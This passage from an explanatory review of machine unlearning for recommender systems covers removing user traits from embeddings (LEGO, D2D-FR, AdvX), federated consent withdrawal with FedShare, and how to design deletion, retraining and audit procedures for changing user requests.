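| SISA with random shards and plain averaging | Any number, if they do not depend on released models | Yes |
| Gupta and colleagues' private voting | Adaptive requests | In principle, but with impractical constants |
| Chourasia and Shah's noisy gradient steps | Adaptive requests | Only with bounded, smooth losses |

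Chourasia and Shah's theorem for non-convex losses comes closest to covering a single neural model without shards. But the usual BPR loss has no upper limit, so an operator would have to change the training objective to use the theorem. The theorem also requires a number of training passes through the data that grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The Gowalla model has 4.5 million parameters, while the CURE4Rec benchmark allowed at most 500 passes.

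There is only experimental evidence for the approximate methods that researchers have tried on neural recommenders. In their 2025 proposal, Lubitzsch and colleagues reported that models could forget sensitive items over many small requests. The results of their larger 2026 benchmark were much less encouraging, and neither study tested requests chosen in response to the model.

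## What if users change which information may be used or inferred?

All the requests so far name records that the operator can remove, but some requests don't. Ana may be happy for a film service to keep her clicks, but not for its model to reveal her gender, which she never told the service. She may also let a service use her clicks for a while, change her mind, and later agree again.

### Traits that nobody entered

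If women and men choose somewhat different films on average, their embeddings differ too, and anyone who knows the gender of some users can train a classifier to guess the gender of the rest. In *Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network on the embeddings and known traits of 80% of users, then used it to guess the traits of the other 20%.

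The attacker's score is its balanced accuracy, the share of correct guesses in each category, averaged over the categories. Random guessing scores 50% for two categories and 33% for three. On MovieLens-1M, with a neural form of matrix factorisation, the attacker scored 76% for gender and 61% for three age groups.

If a user no longer wants a trait to be inferred from their clicks, retraining from scratch does not help, because no clicks are deleted and a new model would learn the same patterns. Attribute unlearning instead keeps the clicks and changes the user embeddings so that they no longer reveal the trait. Since no retrained model can serve as the standard, the usual target is that an attacker can predict the trait from the embeddings no better than chance. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and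 colleagues, 2024) treats chance-level performance as complete removal.

Removing gender from embeddings protects less than a user might expect. The tests give the attacker only the embeddings, so someone who sees Ana's history or her recommendations may still guess her gender. An operator that keeps her clicks can also train another model and infer her gender again. To remove gender, the operator first has to know the gender of the users whose embeddings it changes.

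*Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (2022) describes the earliest method for recommenders, which works during training. A second network tries to predict the trait from the embedding, and the recommender receives that network's gradient with the sign reversed, which pushes the embeddings towards values that make the prediction harder. Escobedo and colleagues extended this to several traits, using one such network for each. In their tests on MovieLens-1M, the setting that best hid gender cut the attacker's score from 70% to 57% and lowered NDCG by 2.4%. Later papers call the method AdvX. An operator using it has to retrain the model whenever the list of protected traits changes.

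Other methods correct a model after it has been trained. *Making Users Indistinguishable* (2023) introduced this approach for traits with two categories, and Chen and colleagues extended it to traits with more categories in D2D-FR. The approach adjusts the embeddings of, for example, women and men until a statistical distance between the two groups is small. A second loss term keeps each user's top 20 items in roughly the same order. For a trait with many categories, D2D-FR moves each group's embeddings towards the distribution of all users, so eight countries need eight comparisons instead of 28 pairwise ones.

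D2D-FR lowered the attacker's score for gender on MovieLens-1M from 76% to 50%, and it reduced NDCG by 1.9% on average across all tests. Removing age took 73 seconds, while retraining the model with the same distance in its training objective took 944 seconds.

### How an earlier trait comes back

Suppose the operator has removed gender from the embeddings and now has to protect age as well. The operator could run the same method again on the corrected embeddings, but the second run would account only for age, which may be related to gender among the service's users.

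In this example, each of eight users has an embedding that is a single yes or no, such as whether the user leans towards musicals. The table shows how many users have a yes.

| | After removing gender | After also removing age |
|---|---|---|
| 3 young women | 2 | 1 |
| 1 young man | 1 | 1 |
| 1 older woman | 0 | 0 |
| 3 older men | 1 | 2 |

In the first column, two of the four women and two of the four men have a yes, so the embedding doesn't reveal gender. It does reveal age, because three of the four young users have a yes and only one of the four older users does. The age step removes this difference by switching one young user to no and one older user to yes. Most young users here are women and most older users are men, and the two switched users happen to be a young woman and an older man. Age is now hidden, but three of the four men have a yes and only one of the four women does, so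 an attacker can guess gender correctly 75% of the time.

Switching the older woman instead of an older man would have hidden both traits. A procedure can find that solution only if it considers both traits at once.

### How LEGO handles a changing list

*LEGO* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for handling lists of protected traits that grow, shrink or change. It uses mutual information to measure how much an embedding reveals about a trait. This is zero when knowing the embedding does not help to guess the trait. In the example, the mutual information between the embedding and gender rises from 0 to 0.19 bits in the age step. At 1 bit, the embedding would reveal gender completely.

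Nobody can calculate this quantity exactly for real embeddings, so LEGO estimates it with a small network that predicts the trait. Let q(a | u) be the probability that the network gives to trait a for a user with embedding u. For a batch of B users, the estimate is

(1/B) Σᵢ log q(aᵢ | uᵢ) − (1/B²) Σᵢ Σⱼ log q(aⱼ | uᵢ).

The first part uses each user's real trait, and the second uses the traits of everyone in the batch. If half the users are women and the network gives each user's real gender a probability of 0.8, the estimate is 0.69. If it gives each gender a probability of 0.5 for every user, the estimate is zero. With a good enough network, the estimate is an upper limit on the true value.

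LEGO then works in two steps:

1. **Calibration.** For each protected trait, it copies the original table of user embeddings. It alternates between improving the network's predictions and moving the embeddings to lower the estimate. If the table drifts further than a set distance ε from the original, LEGO pulls it back to that distance, which protects recommendation quality.
2. **Combination.** It adds up the calibrated tables, U* = α₁U₁ + … + αₖUₖ, with positive weights that sum to one. It chooses the weights that minimise the total estimate for all protected traits.

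The second step is quick because it adjusts only one number per trait, whereas a table for MovieLens-1M with 32 numbers per user has about 193,000. The calibrations are independent, so they can run at the same time.

Suppose a service first protects gender, then gender and age, and then age alone.

| Protected traits | LEGO | One trait after another |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Calibrate a gender table from the original | Remove gender from the original |
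| Gender and age | Calibrate an age table from the original, then fit two weights | Remove age from the previous result |
| Age | Use the stored age table | Remove age from the original |

AdvX would need a new training run at every stage. The last change is never urgent, though, because the operator could keep using the combined table, which still protects age. The only drawback would be any loss in recommendation quality from also protecting gender.

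### How well did it work?

Yu and colleagues tested LEGO on MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and KuaiSAR, a dataset from the Chinese video app Kuaishou that includes two anonymised user features. They used three recommenders, which were LightGCN; NCF, a neural form of matrix factorisation; and MultVAE, which compresses a user's history into an embedding and reconstructs the history from it. Their main baseline was D2D-FR, applied to one trait after another.

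On average, LEGO cut attackers' balanced accuracy by 24.3% and NDCG by 3.4%, while the sequential method cut them by 20.8% and 5.6%. Plain averages over the 24 combinations in the published results give smaller cuts in attackers' accuracy, 22% for LEGO and 16% for the sequential method. The sequential method also got worse as the list of traits grew, with its average cut in attackers' accuracy falling from 25% for one trait to 14% for three.

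The advantage in recommendation quality is less certain because it comes from LightGCN on MovieLens-1M, where the sequential method lost 35% of NDCG in all three tests. In its developers' own tests, D2D-FR reduced recommendation quality by about 1% for the same kind of model on the same data. LEGO had one similar loss, of 34%, when it removed both features from MultVAE on KuaiSAR. Without these four results, each method loses about 1.5%.

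LEGO also did worse than a rival method in several privacy tests. The next table shows the attacker's balanced accuracy on MovieLens-1M, averaged over gender and age, then NDCG@10 after the slash. Both are percentages, and chance accuracy is 41.7%.

| Model | Original | LEGO | One after another | AdvX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 71.9 / 4.1 | 56.3 / 4.0 | 61.1 / 4.2 | 46.7 / 4.1 |
| LightGCN | 67.5 / 4.6 | 50.8 / 4.4 | 44.7 / 3.0 | 61.0 / 2.3 |
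| MultVAE | 68.1 / 4.4 | 53.1 / 4.3 | 50.2 / 4.0 | 41.0 / 2.1 |

LEGO does not have the lowest attack score in any of the three rows. In two of them, the method with the lowest score gave much worse recommendations, so LEGO may still be the better choice. For NCF, AdvX hid the traits better than LEGO without making recommendations worse, though its attack score varied by about seven points between runs.

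KuaiSAR provides little evidence about any of the methods, because the attacker scored only 13% to 15% on the first feature before unlearning, when chance was 12.5%. With NCF, LEGO lowered the attacker's average score across both features from 24.01% to 23.99%, and the sequential method lowered it to 22.2%.

Some of LEGO's best scores are below chance, which should not count in its favour, because an attacker who is reliably wrong about a two-category trait can infer it by reversing every guess. On MovieLens-100K with LightGCN, the attacker averaged 36% for gender and age, though this may be partly noise with only 943 users.

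LEGO could also have been compared with a stronger baseline. Chen and colleagues had already applied D2D-FR to two traits at once by adding a distance for each trait to the same objective. On MovieLens-1M, this lowered the attacker's average score, weighted by the number of categories, to 44%, where chance is 40%, and reduced NDCG by 3.1%. The result is not directly comparable with LEGO's because Chen and colleagues used different age groups, but it suggests that much of the sequential method's trouble comes from treating traits separately and not from D2D-FR itself. The joint version has to run again whenever the list of traits changes, but this hardly matters if a run takes a few minutes and the list changes once a year.

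### What remains in the embeddings and on the disks

LEGO's table for removing gender still reveals age, and its table for removing age still reveals gender, so combining them can restore some information about both. Yu and colleagues measured this effect for gender and occupation with LightGCN on MovieLens-1M.

| Traits removed | Attack on gender | Attack on occupation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 11.4% |
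| Gender | 51.2% | 9.4% |
| Occupation | 70.7% | 4.7% |
| Both | 55.1% | 5.8% |

Removing gender alone brought the attacker close to the 50% expected by chance. After the combination, the attacker regained about a quarter of its original advantage over chance, so LEGO has a milder form of the problem it was meant to solve.

Its theorem does not rule this out. The theorem compares the total mutual information after LEGO's two steps with the total after optimising all the embeddings and weights together, and limits the difference to

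2kL(C + 2ε),

where k is the number of traits, C a limit on the size of the original table, and L a limit on how fast mutual information can change as the embeddings move. The looseness is easiest to see at ε = 0. The embeddings then cannot move at all, so both procedures return the original table and the difference is zero, but the limit is still 2kLC. The theorem also says nothing about how much information the joint optimum leaves behind. In the experiments the two totals were usually close. For LightGCN on MovieLens-1M the estimates were 0.79 and 0.75, so both procedures left a good deal.

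The operator also has to keep the original table, because each new calibration starts from it. That table reveals every trait, so LEGO protects users against someone who obtains the deployed embeddings, but not against someone who gets into the operator's storage.

Changing the list creates another leak. Suppose an attacker obtains the gender table, U₁, while it is in service, and later the combined table, U* = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂. Subtracting α₁U₁ from U* leaves the age table, U₂, apart from its scale, and that table still reveals gender. The attacker does not know the weights, but with two traits only α₁ is needed, and it is easy to try many values. LEGO's tests give the attacker one table at a time, so they would not detect this leak.

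Retraining also undoes the protection, because the new embeddings pick up the traits from the clicks again. An operator who trains a new model every week has to repeat every LEGO calibration before putting each model into service. Running the calibrations in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Ordinary deletion requests also take more work because a departing user has a row in every stored table.

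### One list for everyone, or one for each user?

LEGO gives all users the same protection, which suits a new law or company policy, but individual users may want different things. *Selective Fairness in Recommendation via Prompts* (2022) proposes switches that let each user choose, and later change, which traits recommendations should ignore. The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes earlier systems that train a separate filter for each trait and apply it only when a user asks. For recommenders built on language models, *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) removes one trait with a projection computed directly from a formula, and adds small gated adapters to suppress several traits.

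An operator could imitate this with LEGO by taking different users' rows from different tables. But the choice of table may itself reveal private information. If 90% of users who hide their gender are women, an attacker who can tell which table a row came from can make a good guess at the user's gender without looking at the embedding.

Keeping clicks on users' own devices does not solve the problem either. In federated learning, each phone trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a server, but *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis on Federated Recommender System against Attribute Inference Attacks* (2022) found that even a fully trained federated recommender can leak a significant amount about users' traits. Methods such as D2D-FR compare many users' embeddings, which a phone with one user cannot do. *FedAU2* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs adversarial training on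 each phone. It reverses the gradient only when the phone's adversary has guessed the trait correctly, because a wrong guess gives little useful direction. The adversary's updates can reveal the user's gender to whoever receives them, so the method adds randomness inside the adversary's network to mask it.

### Sharing data and taking it back

Users can also change their consent for the clicks themselves. A user of a federated service may share some history with the server to get better recommendations and later regret it. *Federated Learning and Unlearning for Recommendation with Personalized Data Sharing* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FedShare, a system built for this case.

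In each training round, FedShare's server sends its item embeddings to some of the phones. Each phone adjusts them to its own data and sends them back, and the server averages the results. User embeddings stay on the phones. The server also builds a network of users and items from the clicks people have shared, and uses it to compute a second embedding for each item. Training makes the two embeddings of each item agree.

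When Ana takes back a shared click on the western, FedShare does the following:

1. It deletes the click from the server's network.
2. The phones train for some rounds on the remaining data, which gives a new embedding for each item.
3. The server computes a second version of each embedding from the updated network.
4. It builds another network from only the withdrawn clicks and runs saved copies of old item embeddings through it. The results stand for what the withdrawn clicks contributed.
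5. It adjusts the western's embedding to agree with the version from step 3 and to differ from those in step 4.

Earlier methods store past gradients. FRU keeps the important ones on users' devices, and CUFRU keeps them on the server. FedShare instead needs only a few old item tables. For MovieLens-1M, a table with 32 numbers per item takes about half a megabyte, so ten tables take about five megabytes. Qu and colleagues report that FedShare needed less storage than FRU and CUFRU on all three data sets.

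In the tests, 10% of users shared all their data, 20% shared 30% of it, and the rest shared nothing. Then 30% of the users who had shared data withdrew. If all users had equally long histories, the withdrawn data would be about 5% of all interactions. The table shows NDCG@20.

| Data | Before withdrawal | Retrained | FedShare | FRU | CUFRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.0659 | 0.0651 | 0.0647 | 0.0634 | 0.0633 |
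| Fashion | 0.0074 | 0.0063 | 0.0056 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 |
| Video games | 0.0198 | 0.0191 | 0.0172 | 0.0163 | 0.0159 |

FedShare comes within 1% of retraining on MovieLens-1M and within about 11% on the other two data sets. The fashion row needs some caution because the published user and item counts for that data set are identical to Gowalla's, so either the label or the counts must be wrong.

These scores are weak evidence of removal, and there was no membership test. Like the methods that push deleted items down the ranking, step 5 may go further than retraining would. The saved tables come from training that included the withdrawn clicks, so the server keeps some of the influence it is supposed to remove.

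Qu and colleagues compare FedShare with a model retrained with the withdrawn clicks removed everywhere. But Ana may only want the server to stop holding her click on the western, while her own phone goes on using it. In that case, FedShare should be compared with a model trained as if she had never shared the click but still had it on her phone. The click would still legitimately influence the server through the updates her phone sends. An operator therefore has to ask her whether she wants the click removed everywhere or only from the server.

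FedShare also depends on the remaining users, whose phones must do extra training after each withdrawal. It can't yet remove the influence of someone who took part in the federated training but never shared data.

### When a user opts back in

Suppose Ana withdraws consent in March, the shop corrects its model, and in June she agrees to personalisation again. The shop should then compare its updated model with one trained on the data she allows in June, whatever she allowed before. Bringing back her old embedding or switching off the correction would be the quickest way to restore her recommendations, but the shop can do that only if it has kept the influence of her data since March.

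Her new consent may cover only future purchases, or also the old ones that the shop still holds for its tax records. If the shop has erased her history completely, she starts again as a new customer. With FedShare she would lose less, because her clicks are still on her phone and she can share them again. The server would then train on clicks whose influence it had tried to remove. Nobody has tested how well that works, and FedShare's experiments stop after one round of withdrawals.

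Traits are easier to restore. If Ana no longer minds that the model reflects her gender, an operator using LEGO can go back to a stored table immediately. If the operator has deleted the original table for safety, it can wait for the next retraining, which will restore the trait without extra work.

Her return would also let the operator check the earlier deletion. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026), which is not about recommenders, measures unlearning by how quickly a model relearns the forgotten data. If the shop's model relearned Ana's old tastes in far fewer steps than a model retrained without her data would need, some of her influence had probably survived the deletion.

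That paper's own method uses noise and reversed training to make relearning as slow as possible. This makes sense against an attacker who wants to recover deleted data, but it would penalise a customer who chooses to return. For her, the model should learn at the same pace as one retrained without her data.

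## How should a deletion procedure be designed for changing requests?

Approximate corrections can take effect within minutes, but they leave an unknown amount of influence behind. Retraining from scratch removes all of it, but on a weekly schedule some people wait more than a week. An operator can use both, in a procedure with three layers:

1. Within seconds, the operator stops collecting the data in question and removes it from the user's history and from anything else the service reads when it makes recommendations.
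2. Within minutes, it applies an approximate correction to the model.
3. On a fixed schedule, it trains a new model from scratch on the remaining data and retires the corrected one.

Each layer appears in published research or in a production system. Their combination and order are inferences from that evidence, and nobody seems to have published a test of the whole procedure on a live service.

The procedure goes beyond common practice. According to Kota's *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, privacy teams delete the source data and leave the person out of all future training, but do not retrain existing models. Kota, a product manager at Microsoft, thinks this is defensible if the training was lawful, the request comes from one person and tests show that the model doesn't leak data, because one person's influence is spread over billions of parameters. That argument is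 weaker for a recommender, which has a separate embedding for each user and may include films that only two people watched. Kota notes that no enforcement case has tested the position.

### Removing the data at once

Many recommenders read a user's recent history every time they build a list. If the service deletes the western from Ana's history, her list can change on her next visit, but Ben's list stays the same until the operator corrects or retrains the model.

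A deletion procedure has to stop new data about the user from coming in before it deletes the existing data. Algolia's *Delete a user profile* warns that if a shop keeps sending a customer's events to Algolia's personalisation service after deleting the customer's profile, the service builds a new profile from those events.

Deleting the stored records takes longer, up to a day in Amazon Personalize, according to AWS's *Deleting users and their data with a data deletion job*. Training continues to use the data until the job finishes, so AWS advises customers not to start training or imports in the meantime. If either runs anyway, AWS can't guarantee the deletion and recommends a second deletion job. Customers must also manually delete any recommendations they exported earlier.

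A single list of deletions could bridge this delay. If every recommendation server and every training run checked the list before reading a record, a deletion would take effect at once, and the record could be removed from the databases later. That removal often has to wait. InfoQ (2025) describes a deletion platform at Netflix that gives deletions low priority because they can slow down the databases that serve customers. *Forgotten @ Scale* (2019) describes a system that postpones deletions when a database is busy and never runs them during bulk data loading. The *User Privacy API* of the analytics company Amplitude groups requests into batches and holds each closed batch for three days before deleting the data from all its systems, including back-ups. Requests that arrive in the meantime go into a new batch.

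Deleted data can also come back, which can happen at Netflix after a configuration mistake or when a machine that was offline for a long time reconnects with old records. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) argues that eliminating known violations is much easier than building a perfectly compliant system. Based on the production accounts, an operator could send a click from a deleted test account and check that no profile appears, or restore an old back-up and check that the deleted records stay out of the next training run.

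### Matching the correction to the request

Some kinds of request are more urgent than others, so the second layer does not have to handle every kind. The following assignment is an inference from the evidence in earlier sections.

| Request | At once | In the model |
|---|---|---|
| One film | Drop it from the history | Wait for the next retraining |
| Sensitive category | Drop the purchases and filter the category | Correct within minutes |
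| Whole account | Delete the history and the user's embedding | Wait, unless the user chose very obscure items |
| Spam | Block the accounts and the promoted product | Correct in one batch |
| Withdrawn catalogue | Remove the items from the service | Retrain before the contract's deadline |
| Hidden trait | Stop using any stored value of the trait to recommend | Adjust the embeddings now and after every retraining |
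| Renewed consent | Restore the data that the user allows | Include it in the next run |

An operator should use a correction only if it has worked on their own model over a long series of requests. In ERASE, some methods did more harm than the spam they were supposed to remove. If no method passes, retraining more often is safer. The choice is easier for a shop with a neighbourhood model. Schelter and colleagues treat such a model as a "materialised view", a stored result that the system updates whenever the underlying data change, so the fast correction is exact or nearly so.

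Lubitzsch and colleagues suggest treating unlearning as a problem of choosing the right algorithm, taking into account that some algorithms degrade sharply after a few requests. *FIT to Forget* (2026) does this for language models. It measures how strongly the model's loss responds to small changes in the embedding of the text to be forgotten, sorts requests into three levels by this sensitivity, and uses the level to choose among six unlearning methods. Over a series of requests, this worked substantially better than always using the same method, which tends to push the parameters repeatedly in one direction.

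A recommender's operator could lose a guarantee by selecting methods this way. The proof by Benarroch and colleagues applies only if the procedure adapts solely to public facts, such as the number and size of the requests. Choosing a method based on the deleted data breaks that condition, but choosing one based on the kind of request might satisfy it if the kind is public.

Some methods need a lot of computation before the first deletion. *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026) tested two versions of a method on eight requests, each to remove 1,000 images. The faster version took 461 seconds in total, compared with 9,854 seconds for retraining after every request, which makes it about 21 times as fast. Retraining only once, after the last request, would have taken about 1,600 seconds, which reduces that advantage to about 3.5 times. The other version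 trains extra models during preparation, and its total time for all eight requests was longer than that of retraining after each one.

### Does the order of the queue matter?

If an operator corrects the model for pending requests one at a time, the order of the requests can change the result. A queue of 83 requests has about 10¹²⁴ possible orders. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?*, identify two situations in which searching these orders becomes manageable.

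In one case, each request adds a separate amount to the final error, depending on its place in the queue. The operator can then find the best order by matching requests to places, and sometimes just by sorting them. In the other case, each correction shrinks the differences left by earlier ones, so only the last few requests matter. If every correction halves those differences, ten corrections reduce a difference to about a thousandth of its original size. Finding the best order can still be computationally intractable in this case.

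Wang and colleagues judge the order of deletions by how close the final model comes to a reference based on the retained data. A live service usually has no such reference until it retrains, so their method is more useful for studying a procedure in advance than for managing a queue of requests. If the unlearning method handles batches well, removing the whole batch in one correction avoids having to choose an order.

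### Four policies on one imagined service

The next table compares four policies for a hypothetical service that receives 2,000 account deletions a day, evenly spread, and takes a day to complete one training run. The figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that training time is proportional to the amount of data and that an approximate correction takes 10 seconds per user.

| Policy | Full runs' worth of computation per week | Longest wait | Influence left meanwhile |
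|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain at each request | 14,000 | 1 day | All of it, for 2,000 people at any time |
| Retrain weekly | 1 | 8 days | All of it, for about 9,000 people on average |
| 20 random shards, hourly batches | 166 | 2.2 hours | All of it, for about 140 people on average |
| Approximate correction, weekly retraining | 2.9 | Usually minutes for the correction, 8.3 days for the exact result | An unknown remainder, for about 9,600 people on average |

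At $12 an hour, the rate Grubhub paid for its machine, the four policies would cost about $4 million, $288, $48,000 and $840 a week, respectively.

The sharded policy requires a lot of computation because an hourly batch contains about 83 users. If they are spread independently over 20 shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is 20(1 − 0.95⁸³), or about 19.7, so the operator would retrain on nearly all the data every hour. Reducing the hourly work to a tenth of the data would take about 800 shards, but in tests by Bourtoule and colleagues, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points once the number of shards exceeded 20. The advantage of the hourly policy is a short wait, because 20 small models can train in parallel.

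Each time the operator retrains under the approximate policy, another 2,000 people ask for deletion while the new model trains. The operator corrects the old model for them, but the new one is still learning from their data. The operator therefore has to repeat those corrections on the new model before releasing it, which takes about seven hours because requests keep arriving. Without this step, the new model would bring back influence that the operator had already tried to remove.

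The correction also has to be very fast. At ERASE's target of a thousandfold speedup, each correction would take 86 seconds, but this service receives a request every 43 seconds. If it corrected the model for one person at a time, the queue would grow by 1,000 requests a day. A second machine wouldn't help, because each correction starts from the result of the one before.

Retraining every day is worth comparing with all four. It would take seven runs a week, cost about $2,000 and give everyone an exact result within two days, without the loss of quality that sharding causes. For this service, it looks better than hourly sharding unless two days is too long to wait. The approximate layer would then be needed mainly for sensitive purchases and spam. A service whose models take a week to train couldn't retrain daily.

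### When to retrain early

An exhausted deletion budget is the clearest reason to retrain before the scheduled date. In the earlier example of certified removal, the budget covered 50 deletions, which this service would use up in 36 minutes. The version that Guo and colleagues tested with room for 10,000 removals would last five days, with accuracy about five percentage points lower. Because training takes a day, the operator should start it while the budget still has room for another 2,000 deletions.

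A failed test is another reason to retrain, but tests sometimes fail by chance. If the operator tested the model every hour with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would start about eight unnecessary retraining runs a week. Repeating each failed test with fresh test accounts, and retraining only after two failures, would reduce that to about one every two weeks, if the tests are independent. While the new model trains, the operator should filter sensitive items and keep serving the corrected model, because going back to an older one would restore the influence of everyone deleted since then.

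The third reason to retrain from scratch is a large or coordinated request. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a guild of romance novelists whose members vote to have all their books deleted from a language model. Separate certificates for each member don't cover such a group, and retraining is simpler than certifying the group jointly because it removes everyone's data at once.

Counting requests can reveal some of these groups. If requests average 83 an hour, random variation is typically about 9 either way, so 120 in an hour would be very unlikely by chance. Real request rates also vary with the time of day and the news, so the operator should compare each hour with the same hour in other weeks. Counting would miss thirty guild members who spread their requests over a week. A group is easier to detect when an organisation asks on behalf of its members, because the organisation identifies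 the group.

### Placing likely leavers together

An operator that uses shards may want to group the people most likely to request deletion in a few of them. In the simulation by Bourtoule and colleagues, one country had 10% of the people but made about half of the requests. If the imagined service put such a group in two of its 20 shards, an hourly batch would still reach 18.3 shards on average, compared with 19.7 under random placement, because the other half of the requests would reach most of the remaining shards. If the group made 90% of the requests, the average would drop to 8.8. Grouping therefore works best when nearly all requests come from a small, predictable group, or when batches are small.

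Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair*, describe a second strategy of putting the users most likely to request deletion in the last slice of each shard. Deleting someone from the last of ten slices repeats only 18% of the shard's training, compared with 70% for an average deletion. But an hourly batch has about four people per shard, and a single person from an early slice eliminates most of this reduction in retraining. If half of the requests came from users placed in the last slice, all four people would be in that slice only about 6% of the time.

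Predicting who will leave can also weaken the guarantee. If the prediction uses people's clicks, the partition depends on data they may later delete, which is the objection to RecEraser's clusters. Predicting from the country of registration avoids using clicks but can still group people by social background. Zhang, Pan and colleagues cite evidence that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to want their data removed. In their tests on income, banking and reoffending data, sharded training gave fairer predictions than full retraining when deletions were uneven. They tested classifiers, so the result may not carry over to recommendations for a shard full of likely leavers.

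### Withdrawing old releases and checkpoints

Operators usually keep the previous model in case the new one fails. Suppose the imagined service retrains weekly and keeps each retired model for 30 days. Someone who requests deletion just after a run starts waits 8 days for a model trained without their data, and the last model trained on their data is deleted after 38 days. The operator should count that storage time as part of the deletion time. Before going back to an old model, the operator must apply every deletion made since that model's training data was fixed.

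The guarantee of Benarroch and colleagues is stricter because it does not allow old releases or checkpoints. It also rules out methods such as *Obliviate* and LEGO, which store values influenced by deleted data.

Frequent releases also give observers more versions to compare, and Cohen and colleagues showed that this can expose even people who never asked for deletion. Hourly updates produce 168 versions a week, each differing from the last by about 83 people's data, while a weekly update combines 14,000 people's data in one change. The operator could therefore remove the data from histories and add filters immediately, but publish ordinary corrections only once a day.

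### Models that reuse the embeddings

A company may train one model to find candidate items, then use its embeddings in other models that rank those items or choose advertisements. Retraining the first model does not remove Ana's influence from the others. IAPP's *Data retention in a distributed system* counts a machine-learning model as derived data and advises organisations to know where all such data are and how stale they are. For a recommender, that means recording which data, embeddings and logged predictions went into each model.

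The waiting times add up along such a chain. If each model retrains weekly on its own schedule, and each run takes a day, the longest wait is 8 days for the first model, 16 for the second, 24 for the third and 32 for the fourth. If each later model instead starts retraining as soon as the one before it finishes, the longest wait for the fourth model is 11 days.

Another reason to retrain the models together is that retraining can rotate the embeddings, and a second model trained on the old ones would process the new ones incorrectly. The operator would have to retrain that model or map the new embeddings back to the old positions. The map would depend on embeddings that still carry the influence of the deleted data, so retraining is preferable.

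### Keeping proof without keeping the data

An auditor needs to know when a request arrived, when each database removed the data, which models had learned from it and when clean models replaced them. The operator can record this without keeping any clicks, but it needs some way to recognise the person. An ordinary hash of a customer number protects poorly because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. A keyed hash, which also uses a secret key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The operator can also use the keyed hash to recognise a deleted customer in a restored back-up. Once the last back-up with that person's data has expired, the operator can destroy the keyed hash too, unless it still needs the hash as proof.

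In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) built a more detailed record for language models, logging the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete an example, the system goes back to a checkpoint from before the example's first use and replays the rest of the training with that example's weight set to zero. All 2.8 billion parameters of the replayed model matched those of a separately run reference. For that model, the log took about 4 megabytes, while one checkpoint took 11 gigabytes.

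Replaying saves little time if the deleted data are scattered. If m deleted examples are at random positions in a single pass, about m/(m + 1) of the training must be repeated on average, which is half for one example and 95% for 20. Closing an account with 177 interactions, the average at Bol, would mean repeating more than 99% of the training. For a recommender, the log would be more useful as evidence that a scheduled retraining followed the stated procedure.

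The log contains the identifiers of the training examples, so X recommends replacing them with keyed markers. Clean replay data don't prove that the operator has removed the person's data from back-ups, caches and old checkpoints. Stored hashes don't protect against a dishonest operator that controls both the model and the log, since it could replace both. Sending the hashes to an outside party when each run finishes would make later changes detectable, but that party would still have to trust that the operator recorded the run honestly.
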